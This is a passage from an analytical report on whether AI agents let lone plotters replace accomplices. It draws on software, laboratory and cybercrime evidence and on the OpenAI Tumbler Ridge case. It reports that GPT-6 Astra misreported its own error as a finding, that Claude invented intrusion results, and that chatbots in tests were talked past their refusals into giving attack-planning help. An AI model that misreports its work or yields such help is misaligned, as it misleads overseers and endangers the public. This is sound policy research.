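Governments have been wrong about terrorists and advanced weapons before. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because its leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons of mass destruction to Al Qaeda, but he had none. Al Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, but the deaths apparently came from the blasts rather than the gas. The Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and at its height ruled more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical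 weapons were crude.

The Islamic State does not fit Sandbrink's argument well. It had plenty of labour and money, and in its own territory it did not have to hide from the police, although its enemies were bombing it. A shortage of trustworthy helpers is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results. A shortage of expertise might explain them, which would fit Amodei's argument better. Earlier false alarms are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but they concerned groups that had no AI to make up for missing experts.

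Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from AI may not want to use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Righetti's estimates support the last point. Of people who put at least a month into such a project, about a third would carry on for three months and only 8% for a year. But if AI agents cut a year's work to three months, about four times as many people would last long enough to finish, which would weaken Amodei's point about patience.

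The people most likely to want indiscriminate killing may also gain the most from not needing accomplices. CSIS notes that even the Islamic State would not have wanted to infect its own supporters, and sees more danger in cults and in individuals who hate society as a whole. Their indiscriminate aims also make it hard for them to recruit, as the founders of R.I.S.E. found. An AI agent might still refuse to help with a plan like theirs, but not out of fear for its own family, as a recruit with relatives in Chicago might.

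Amodei answers the objection about motive by arguing that even an extremely rare one "only has to materialize once". That is true of a single catastrophic attack, but the person with the motive must also stay undetected and succeed, conditions that Righetti's estimates already include. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.15%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in twenty years would be about 3%. At 1% a year, it would be about 18%. Glazzard and his co-authors object that spending money and attention on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for the attacks that terrorists commit now. Their objection is stronger if the yearly chance is 0.15% than if it is 1%, and the evidence is not yet good enough to tell which figure is closer.

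## How much teamwork AI has replaced so far

So far, AI has replaced teamwork mainly in work done on computers. In May 2026, one engineer supervised AI agents through a software project that might have taken three people a year. In a 2025 laboratory trial, however, beginners with AI completed the main set of tasks no more often than beginners without it. Both results are relevant to the claim that AI agents could supply the skill and labour a lone plotter lacks, but each is comparable to only part of a plot. No experiment has yet measured the smallest team that an attack would need.

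### One engineer and 64 agents

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running software written in JavaScript. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

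If that estimate is right, AI cut the human work from about 1,100 engineer-days to 11. The true reduction was probably smaller, because Sumner may have worked long days and the team kept correcting the new code afterwards. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

The headcount fell only from three to one, and even that comparison is partly hypothetical. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. AI therefore made possible a project that would otherwise have had no team. Most people who want to kill on a large scale also have no team.

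The project also shows that agents have coordination problems. About two minutes after the main translation began, some copies of Claude were setting aside or erasing work that others had not yet saved. Sumner stopped them by changing their instructions and dividing them into four groups of 16. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the author's reasoning. A human team can organise itself the same way, but Sumner could reorganise 64 agents by editing their instructions, without having to win their trust or worry that one would go to the police. This supports Sandbrink's argument that AI could make large projects easier to coordinate in secret.

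The project was unusually suitable for AI because the agents had a working original to copy and an existing set of tests that made more than a million automatic checks on each of three operating systems. Whenever a test failed, Claude could try again. Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests, and the team had to fix them later. Someone planning an attack has no such tests, and may not learn that a step has failed until it is too late to repeat it.

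The one remaining human, Sumner, was also an expert. He had written the first version of Bun alone, and he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" in a blog post (2026). Bun is good evidence that AI can replace an expert's colleagues when a computer can check the work, but it is little evidence of what a beginner could do with the same agents.

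### Research that is harder to check

Agents do worse on work that a person has to judge. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

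Hong, Burnham and Bye write that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had handed it in, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of the job. The models tended to do well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and badly on those that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

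An expert would probably have caught that mistake quickly and still saved time by using the agent, but a beginner might have believed the finding and built the next experiment on it. How much of an assistant's work the agent can replace therefore depends partly on whether the user can spot its mistakes.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This may change soon. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

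Freelance work gives a more direct measure of how often AI can replace a hired helper. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

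In the earlier example, a plotter who needed three helpers had a 49% chance of approaching an informant or officer. If AI had a 15.8% chance of being able to do each helper's job, and the plotter recruited only for the remaining jobs, that risk would fall to 42%. With a 50% chance per job, it would fall to 27%. This rough calculation assumes that a plot's tasks resemble freelance projects and that the plotter can tell when the AI has failed. A plotter may also accept work that a paying client would refuse, in which case AI could replace more helpers than the index suggests.

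These figures date quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that the longest software tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had grown within a year from 18 minutes of human work to more than two hours. Seven months later, Sumner's agents worked around the clock for 11 days. The two results do not measure the same thing, because Sumner was watching the agents, but they suggest that the limits on planning and research are moving fast.

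AI may ease the limits on physical work more slowly. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that once AI can produce new ideas with almost no effort, the main constraint becomes the equipment, materials and money needed to test them. Simulations can rule out some bad ideas but cannot replace experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions that work only in the simulation. A plotter with many AI-generated plans would still have to find out which ones worked.

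### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with five harmless tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. Together, the tasks resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

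The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Staff taught safety but gave no technical help.

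| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, the AI group did slightly worse, but so few people succeeded in either group that the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

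Other results suggest a modest benefit. AI users completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the results, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

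Participants' difficulties help explain why the benefit was small. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

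Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, set a first threshold of ten more successes in every hundred science graduates. In the trial, the effect on completing the core tasks probably lay between a fall of about ten percentage points and a rise of about seven, so models from mid-2025 seem to have fallen short of that threshold, at least for people who had eight weeks and no homework. But a third of the participants came from sciences other than biology and about a fifth from the humanities and other fields, so they were not the graduates Righetti had in mind.

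Everyone in the trial worked alone, which is its most important limitation for questions about group size. The researchers blocked email and messaging and told participants in both groups to work independently. Comparing the groups therefore shows how much AI adds to a lone beginner's chances, but not whether AI is as good as an experienced colleague, because nobody in the trial had one. Testing that would take a third group, with a human mentor and no AI.

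The trial's conditions were also easier than a plotter's would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, allowed unlimited attempts and simplified some of the steps. They set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. But a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the trial did not allow.

More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without human guidance, which weakens the view that beginners need a teacher for every practical skill. Experts had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it beside a colleague. Much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about tacit knowledge may still hold for the later tasks, which few people finished.

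### Do newer models change the picture?

The AI models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026) still relies on the trial's results for the effect of AI on beginners' laboratory work. The review contrasts them with a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But they fit the pattern in the software and research results that AI helps most before anyone has to handle equipment.

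Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that disputes the reassuring reading of the trial. It argues that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that current models can give accurate guidance through difficult procedures. The older models often gave the trial's participants wrong answers, a problem that accurate guidance would remove. Only another trial can show whether beginners could now physically carry out the advice.

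There is some evidence that models can supply knowledge that people used to get from colleagues. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote a test of practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A model can store those facts, but beginners in Active Site's trial still struggled when they had access to models including o3. They may not have known what to ask or which answers to doubt.

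People with some training may get more from the same advice. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system whose AI agents helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Transformer reports that in AI companies' own tests, models generally sped up experts' work but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail. Most of the biosecurity experts its reporter interviewed in early 2026 worried more about skilled attackers than untrained ones.

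In September 2026 Anthropic said that models such as Claude Opus 4, which Active Site's participants also used, had been well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Anthropic's uncertainty is not a measurement of what those models can do, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as a description of late 2026.

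### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots could in principle do the lab work that the beginners could not. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Another system, BioMARS, which combined AI agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand and could detect some of its own errors. About two-thirds of Active Site's AI group managed that task, so a machine can now take over at least some of the skills that a beginner has to learn.

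These demonstrations started with working robots in stocked laboratories, where people had already chosen and installed the equipment and decided what it should be able to do. An agent that controls a robot replaces the person at the bench, but someone still has to buy, set up and repair the machine. A lone plotter would have to learn to do that work or pay someone else to do it.

A company with an automated laboratory can run experiments for many customers at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an arrangement in which OpenAI's GPT-5 model chose experiments aimed at making a protein more cheaply, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The model then used the results to choose the next round. People still prepared and loaded supplies and oversaw the equipment. The project shows that AI can direct a long series of experiments with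 very little human labour per experiment. However, the task suited automation because a machine can mix and measure thousands of small samples in the same way.

More varied work is harder to automate. Transformer reported in early 2026 that many bioengineering tasks were still too complex and had too many steps for a remotely operated laboratory to do from start to finish. Tomašev and colleagues think that large-scale AI science may depend on purpose-built robots that do not yet exist in sufficient numbers.

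A plotter who rented time in an automated laboratory would need fewer accomplices, but the company's staff would still handle the materials and see the orders, even without knowing the purpose of the work. In the earlier model, their scrutiny would count towards *r*, the chance of discovery from outside the plot. An automated laboratory can therefore replace a team of technicians only if its owner allows the work.

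### Office work and intrusions

Plots also need people to make arrangements, and AI can already do much ordinary administration. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could fill in online forms, update customer records and do research on the internet. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. An assistant that failed more than a quarter of such tasks would need supervision, but one person could probably supervise several.

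Computer crime offers the clearest cases of AI doing a criminal team's work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal, apparently working alone, had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The company said that attacks like these would otherwise have required a team.

That November, Anthropic described a larger campaign by a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its results.

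Cutting human work by 80–90% does not necessarily cut the number of people by as much. If ten operators had shared the work equally, one or two could do what remained. But a state agency has no shortage of trusted staff, so it could keep all ten and attack more targets. The November case is therefore better evidence of how much labour an AI agent can save than of how small the group was.

Anthropic detected both operations through suspicious use of its own service and closed the accounts. Its reports do not attribute either discovery to an accomplice's confession. The criminal in the August case had no known accomplice but relied on Anthropic, which could see the work. Extortion victims also learn of the crime when the criminal demands money, whereas spies try to stay unnoticed.

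By September 2026, ABC News reports, Anthropic had gone further, saying that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. The company had found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware sellers, state-sponsored propaganda groups and politically motivated individuals, among others. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its newer Fable or Mythos models. The others therefore show what people did with weaker AI than is now on sale.

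Anthropic's reports cannot show how often one person succeeds alone, because the company says it chose its most notable and novel cases. It also has reason to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective. It sees only what people do with its own models, and the reports omit any criminals it failed to notice.

One of the September cases concerned biology, but we can learn little from it about lone plotters. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The research might have had a legitimate purpose, and grant applicants expect other people to read and judge their proposals. The applicant seems more like a scientist seeking money for risky work than a person trying to avoid witnesses.

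Intrusions are also easier to automate than mass-casualty plots. Agents can do nearly all the work through a computer, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A spy may be satisfied with a campaign that gets into a few of 30 targets, but someone with one chance to carry out an attack cannot accept the same failure rate. The intrusion cases are evidence about whether AI could replace the people who handle a violent plot's research and planning, and perhaps its online administration, but not those who would have to obtain materials, make a weapon or be present at the attack.

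### From hours saved to people removed

The uneven results matter because people must still do the parts of a project that AI cannot. Suppose an attack would take ten people nine months, or 90 person-months: 30 for research and planning, 40 for laboratory work and 20 for operations. As before, each person has a 25% chance of exposing the plot over nine months. The division of work and the savings below are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real plot.

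| Human work that AI removes | Person-months left | People needed for nine months | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 94% |
| 80% of research, half of operations | 56 | About 6 | 83% |
| All research and operations | 40 | About 4 or 5 | 72% |
| 80% of research, half of operations, half of laboratory work | 36 | 4 | 68% |
| 90% of everything | 9 | 1 | 25% |

Even with perfect AI agents for research and operations, the project in this example would still need four or five people. For one person to finish it in nine months, AI would also have to save a large amount of laboratory labor, and the evidence that it can is weakest there. Teams would shrink much faster on projects with less physical work, which is probably why the best examples of one person doing a team's work come from software and computer crime.

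The hours of work a plot takes also don't fully determine how many people it needs. One person may have enough time for a project but lack a necessary skill, so having AI do most of a specialist's work does not help unless it can also do the rest or teach it. Some tasks need several people at the same moment, as the Paris attacks did. A plotter who is willing to wait can manage with fewer people, but risks detection for longer.

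AI may also make existing groups more dangerous without making them smaller. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with problems, but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they are better able to act on the same information. If so, the first serious effect of AI on difficult weapons might appear in a small group with one or two trained members, where an accomplice could still reveal the plot.

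The evidence so far fits Sandbrink's version of the argument better than Amodei's. Sumner was an expert who managed without colleagues, and results from Epoch and the AI companies suggest that skilled people can use imperfect agents because they recognise the agents' mistakes. Anthropic's September report suggests that unskilled people have begun to gain experts' abilities in computer crime, as Amodei feared, but Active Site found little sign of this in laboratory work with mid-2025 models. AI may therefore already reduce the number of helpers a trained biologist needs, but an untrained person probably still needs help from someone with expertise.

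In a direct test, researchers would give the same harmless project, from planning to finished product, to lone workers and teams of several sizes, some with AI agents and some without. They could then see how large a team without AI had to be to match one person with it. Active Site's results suggest that such a trial would have to be big. If 6.6% of lone workers succeeded without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A comparison group of 320 three-person teams would require another 960 people. The AI models would probably be out of date by the time the trial ended.

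## AI companies as witnesses to a plot

Everything a plotter asks a hosted AI service to do passes through the provider's computers, and the provider can search records of those requests automatically. Anthropic caught the intruders who used Claude through their activity on its service. A plotter who uses a hosted service instead of accomplices has fewer people who might inform on the plot, but the company running the service might detect it.

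Let *c* be the chance that the provider exposes the plot in time for the police to stop it. As before, *p* is the person's own risk of giving the plot away. One person using the service then escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If *p* is 25%, a team of ten faces a 94% risk of detection, and *c* would have to be about 92% for one person with AI to face the same risk. To match the risk for a team of three, *c* would have to be 44%. If *p* is only 5%, a *c* of 37% would be enough to match the risk for a team of ten.

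For the provider to expose a plot, its software must flag the conversation, its staff must decide to tell the police, and the police must act in time. If these steps have chances of 80%, 50% and 50%, the chance of exposure by the provider, *c*, is 20%, and the lone plotter's total risk of exposure rises from 25% to 40%. Flawless software would raise *c* only to 25%.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

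On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt. She had no known accomplice.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. According to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, that the software flagged her conversations several times that month.

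O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. According to Mother Jones, a group of alarmed employees debated whether to contact the police before company leaders decided against it. OpenAI later said it has to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy, and that unnecessary police involvement can distress people and their families.

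Survivors and victims' families dispute this account. They have filed 37 complaints (seven in April and 30 in September 2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaints allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the September complaints, the department responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the department's head took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it.

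Either way, people at OpenAI knew enough to consider calling the police but did not call them. It is harder to judge how clear the warning was. None of the June 2025 conversations were public when Mother Jones published its investigation in April 2026. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that some of the shooter's chats came out in September.

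After OpenAI closed her account, she opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media investigation which alleges that she shared violent fantasies with the chatbot in the months before the attack. If so, the ban limited OpenAI's ability to monitor her more than it limited her use of ChatGPT.

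### Would a report have prevented the attack?

The police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at some point they had taken guns from the house and later returned them. She used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized against her will and had posted violent material online. Like many lone attackers, she had worried other people, but no one stopped her.

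A report from OpenAI would still have given police something more specific than general worry, because the company held written descriptions of gun violence. An officer who connected those with the fire and the confiscated guns might have seen a pattern that neither the police nor the company could see alone. But the report would have arrived eight months before the attack, and the officer might have had no grounds for an arrest. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that police often fail to respond properly to such reports.

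### What changed at OpenAI and in Canadian law

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police "several months" before the letter. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the change. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force before the shooting, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for such a review, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Altman told him the review was already under way. Solomon also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

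Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and regularly review how sensitive its software is to signs of violence. These commitments are voluntary. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are the ones who make money from the product.

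Canada has not yet passed a law in response, but the government introduced the *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34) on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations", which could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police. According to dig.watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, the companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting.

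The bill is more specific about social media companies, which would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to disclose how many notifications they made and to which police forces. The words "if any" suggest that a company could comply with this clause without having any criteria. Disclosure would at least let outsiders see how many people a company reports each year.

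The bill was still before a parliamentary committee when MediaPolicy.ca published *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* on 5 December 2026. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether he meant this bill or a separate one. British Columbia has asked the federal government to amend the criminal law so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

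### Other plots that involved chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has collected cases in which plotters used AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but a few lines later refers to an analysis of twelve violent plots. The introduction does not explain the difference, so "about a dozen" is the safest figure.

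The number of people in each plot matters because a group that uses a chatbot has not replaced its members with AI. Five cases described by ICCT or Mother Jones each involved one known plotter or suspect.

| Case | Known plotters | Outcome | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 1 | A military veteran blew up a vehicle outside a hotel | Not stopped beforehand |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | 1 (accused) | Two people killed and six injured | OpenAI found the suspect's account afterwards and told the police |
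| School in Finland, May 2025 | 1 | A boy stabbed three girls | Not stopped beforehand |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 1 | Eight people killed | OpenAI closed an account eight months earlier but told the police only after the attack |
| Montreal, August 2026 | 1 (suspect) | Police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack | Not public |

Four of the five plots ended in attacks, but this does not show that companies usually miss plots, because attacks are widely reported, while a company's tip that leads to a police visit may never become public.

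None of these attacks seems to have required a team, so AI probably did not replace accomplices in any of them, though it may have replaced a confidant. The Finnish boy made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, which gave the provider plenty of opportunity to notice. In the Florida case, the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT for practical help about three minutes before he began shooting, too late for any human reviewer to respond. His earlier conversations had included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court, but a worried student or a crime novelist might ask about the same things.

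Established groups also use chatbots. ICCT cites interviews in which militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Cambridge University researchers that they use AI "a lot". AI seems to be making this large group more capable rather than smaller.

### How a company differs from a reluctant accomplice

A person who refuses to join a plot withholds help and also becomes a witness. The two recruits who turned against R.I.S.E. in Chicago did both. A chatbot's refusal only withholds help, unless the AI company notices the request and acts on it.

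Asking a chatbot repeatedly can be much safer for a plotter than approaching several people. Suppose that ten potential accomplices each have a 25% chance of reporting the plotter. Approaching all ten carries a 94% risk of exposure. If a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests and nobody reviews the refusals, ten attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, with no risk of exposure. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once may refuse every similar request, but the plotter loses little by trying.

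Refusals are also unreliable. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots in May 2026. All four refused at first but then supplied attack-planning information, and one locked the investigators' account only afterwards. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes a larger test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, in which three in five of more than 130 models failed. The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, even if it had refused hundreds of other requests, but one such answer may be all a persistent plotter needs.

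*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders, as some human subordinates do. The paper is mainly concerned with government, but the idea also applies to private plots. If every agent reliably refused to take part in a murder, a plotter would still have to recruit people for any plainly criminal task.

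However, an agent may not know what a task is for. Aum's factory workers could believe that they were helping to defend their community, and a plotter can give an agent an equally innocent explanation. An agent that follows the law also need not report anyone to the police, so it would restore only the chance that a subordinate refuses to help.

Blocking goes further than refusal because the company or its software intervenes to stop a use of the service. It may have been the right response to the grant application for virus research that Anthropic reported in September 2026, since the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments. ABC News does not report that the company told the authorities. There was no evidence of a plan to hurt anyone, so alerting them could have made a scientist a suspect. Blocking denied the applicant help without accusing anyone,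 though the applicant could still look for it elsewhere.

Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biological questions in its newer models, such as Claude Fable 5. These restrictions protect the public even if the company never identifies a plotter, because they reduce *q*, the chance that a plan succeeds if nobody stops it, rather than raising *c*. They are so broad that they will also hinder legitimate researchers.

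Banning a user who has described killing people is a poor response. In Tumbler Ridge, the ban left a possible attacker free to continue and the police uninformed. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's risk by sending the user to another chatbot.

Reporting a user to the police is an AI company's closest equivalent to what the Chicago recruits did. The company could even act like an informant, by telling the police and leaving the account open while they investigate. But it would be serving someone it believed might kill, and if its model kept giving advice, a court might later have to decide whether the model had encouraged the plot. Critics of FBI stings already say that human informants encourage plots.

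An accomplice might instead talk the plotter out of the attack. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends that companies develop ways to intervene "beyond refusal and account termination". OpenAI has promised to direct users in distress to local services. Helping someone who is angry and suicidal might prevent an attack without involving the police. But a determined plotter can ignore a helpline number, and the company may never learn whether its advice worked.

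### How many innocent people would companies report?

Attackers are so rare that even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people. If a service has 1.2 billion users and its software wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent ones over a year, it flags 120,000 innocent people.

PIRUS-Plots contains 674 mass-casualty plots over 32 years, or about 21 a year, in the United States, which now has about 340 million people. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would produce about 74 plots a year. The database covers only ideologically motivated crimes, which leaves out many school shootings, so suppose there are 100 plots a year, each with one plotter. If the software flags 90 of the plotters, only about one in 1,300 flagged users is planning an attack.

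Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but the stricter they are, the more plotters they will miss. The table illustrates this with invented rates. Reviewers with a flexible rule report 80% of the flagged plotters and 1% of the innocent people. Reviewers with a strict rule, which requires a clear target, means and time, report 20% of the plotters and 0.05% of the innocent people.

| Rule for telling the police | Plotters reported | Plotters missed | Innocent people reported |
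|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone the software flags | 90 | 10 | 120,000 |
| Flexible rule | 72 | 28 | 1,200 |
| Strict rule | 18 | 82 | 60 |

Reporting everyone would be useless. The police would get more names in a year than the 108,000 potential threats the FBI documented in over three years, and the false leads would tie up investigators, as they do in Kaplan's model. The choice between the other two rules is harder. Moving from the strict rule to the flexible one, as OpenAI has in effect done, means reporting four times as many plotters but twenty times as many innocent people.

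Whether finding 54 more plotters justifies 1,200 mistaken reports depends on how the police respond to them. Checking existing records does little harm, but sending armed officers to a suicidal teenager's home could do a great deal. In some countries, the police might also use such reports against people who have merely criticised the government.

The reviewing workload also depends on the period the false alarm rate covers. At half an hour per case, 120,000 cases would occupy about 30 full-time reviewers for a year. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01% of users every week, the company would have about 6.2 million cases a year and need about 1,600 reviewers. A company under pressure to cut costs might make its software less sensitive instead of hiring them, and outsiders would not notice.

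More reviewers would not solve the lack of context, because reviewers see what a person typed but not whether that person owns a gun, has just lost a job or writes thrillers. Schools, employers and police forces sometimes use threat assessment teams, in which mental health and law enforcement specialists gather such information before deciding what to do. OpenAI now consults experts of this kind on difficult cases, but an expert who can read only the chat still lacks that information.

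### Privacy and lost witnesses

A company has to scan all its users' conversations to find a few plotters. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and they may stop if they fear that a stranger will read what they write. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the uniquely private nature of conversations with ChatGPT. That policy protects a very large number of unhappy people who are no danger to anyone else. But many mass shooters are also suicidal, so reviewers cannot neatly separate users who might harm only themselves from those who might attack others.

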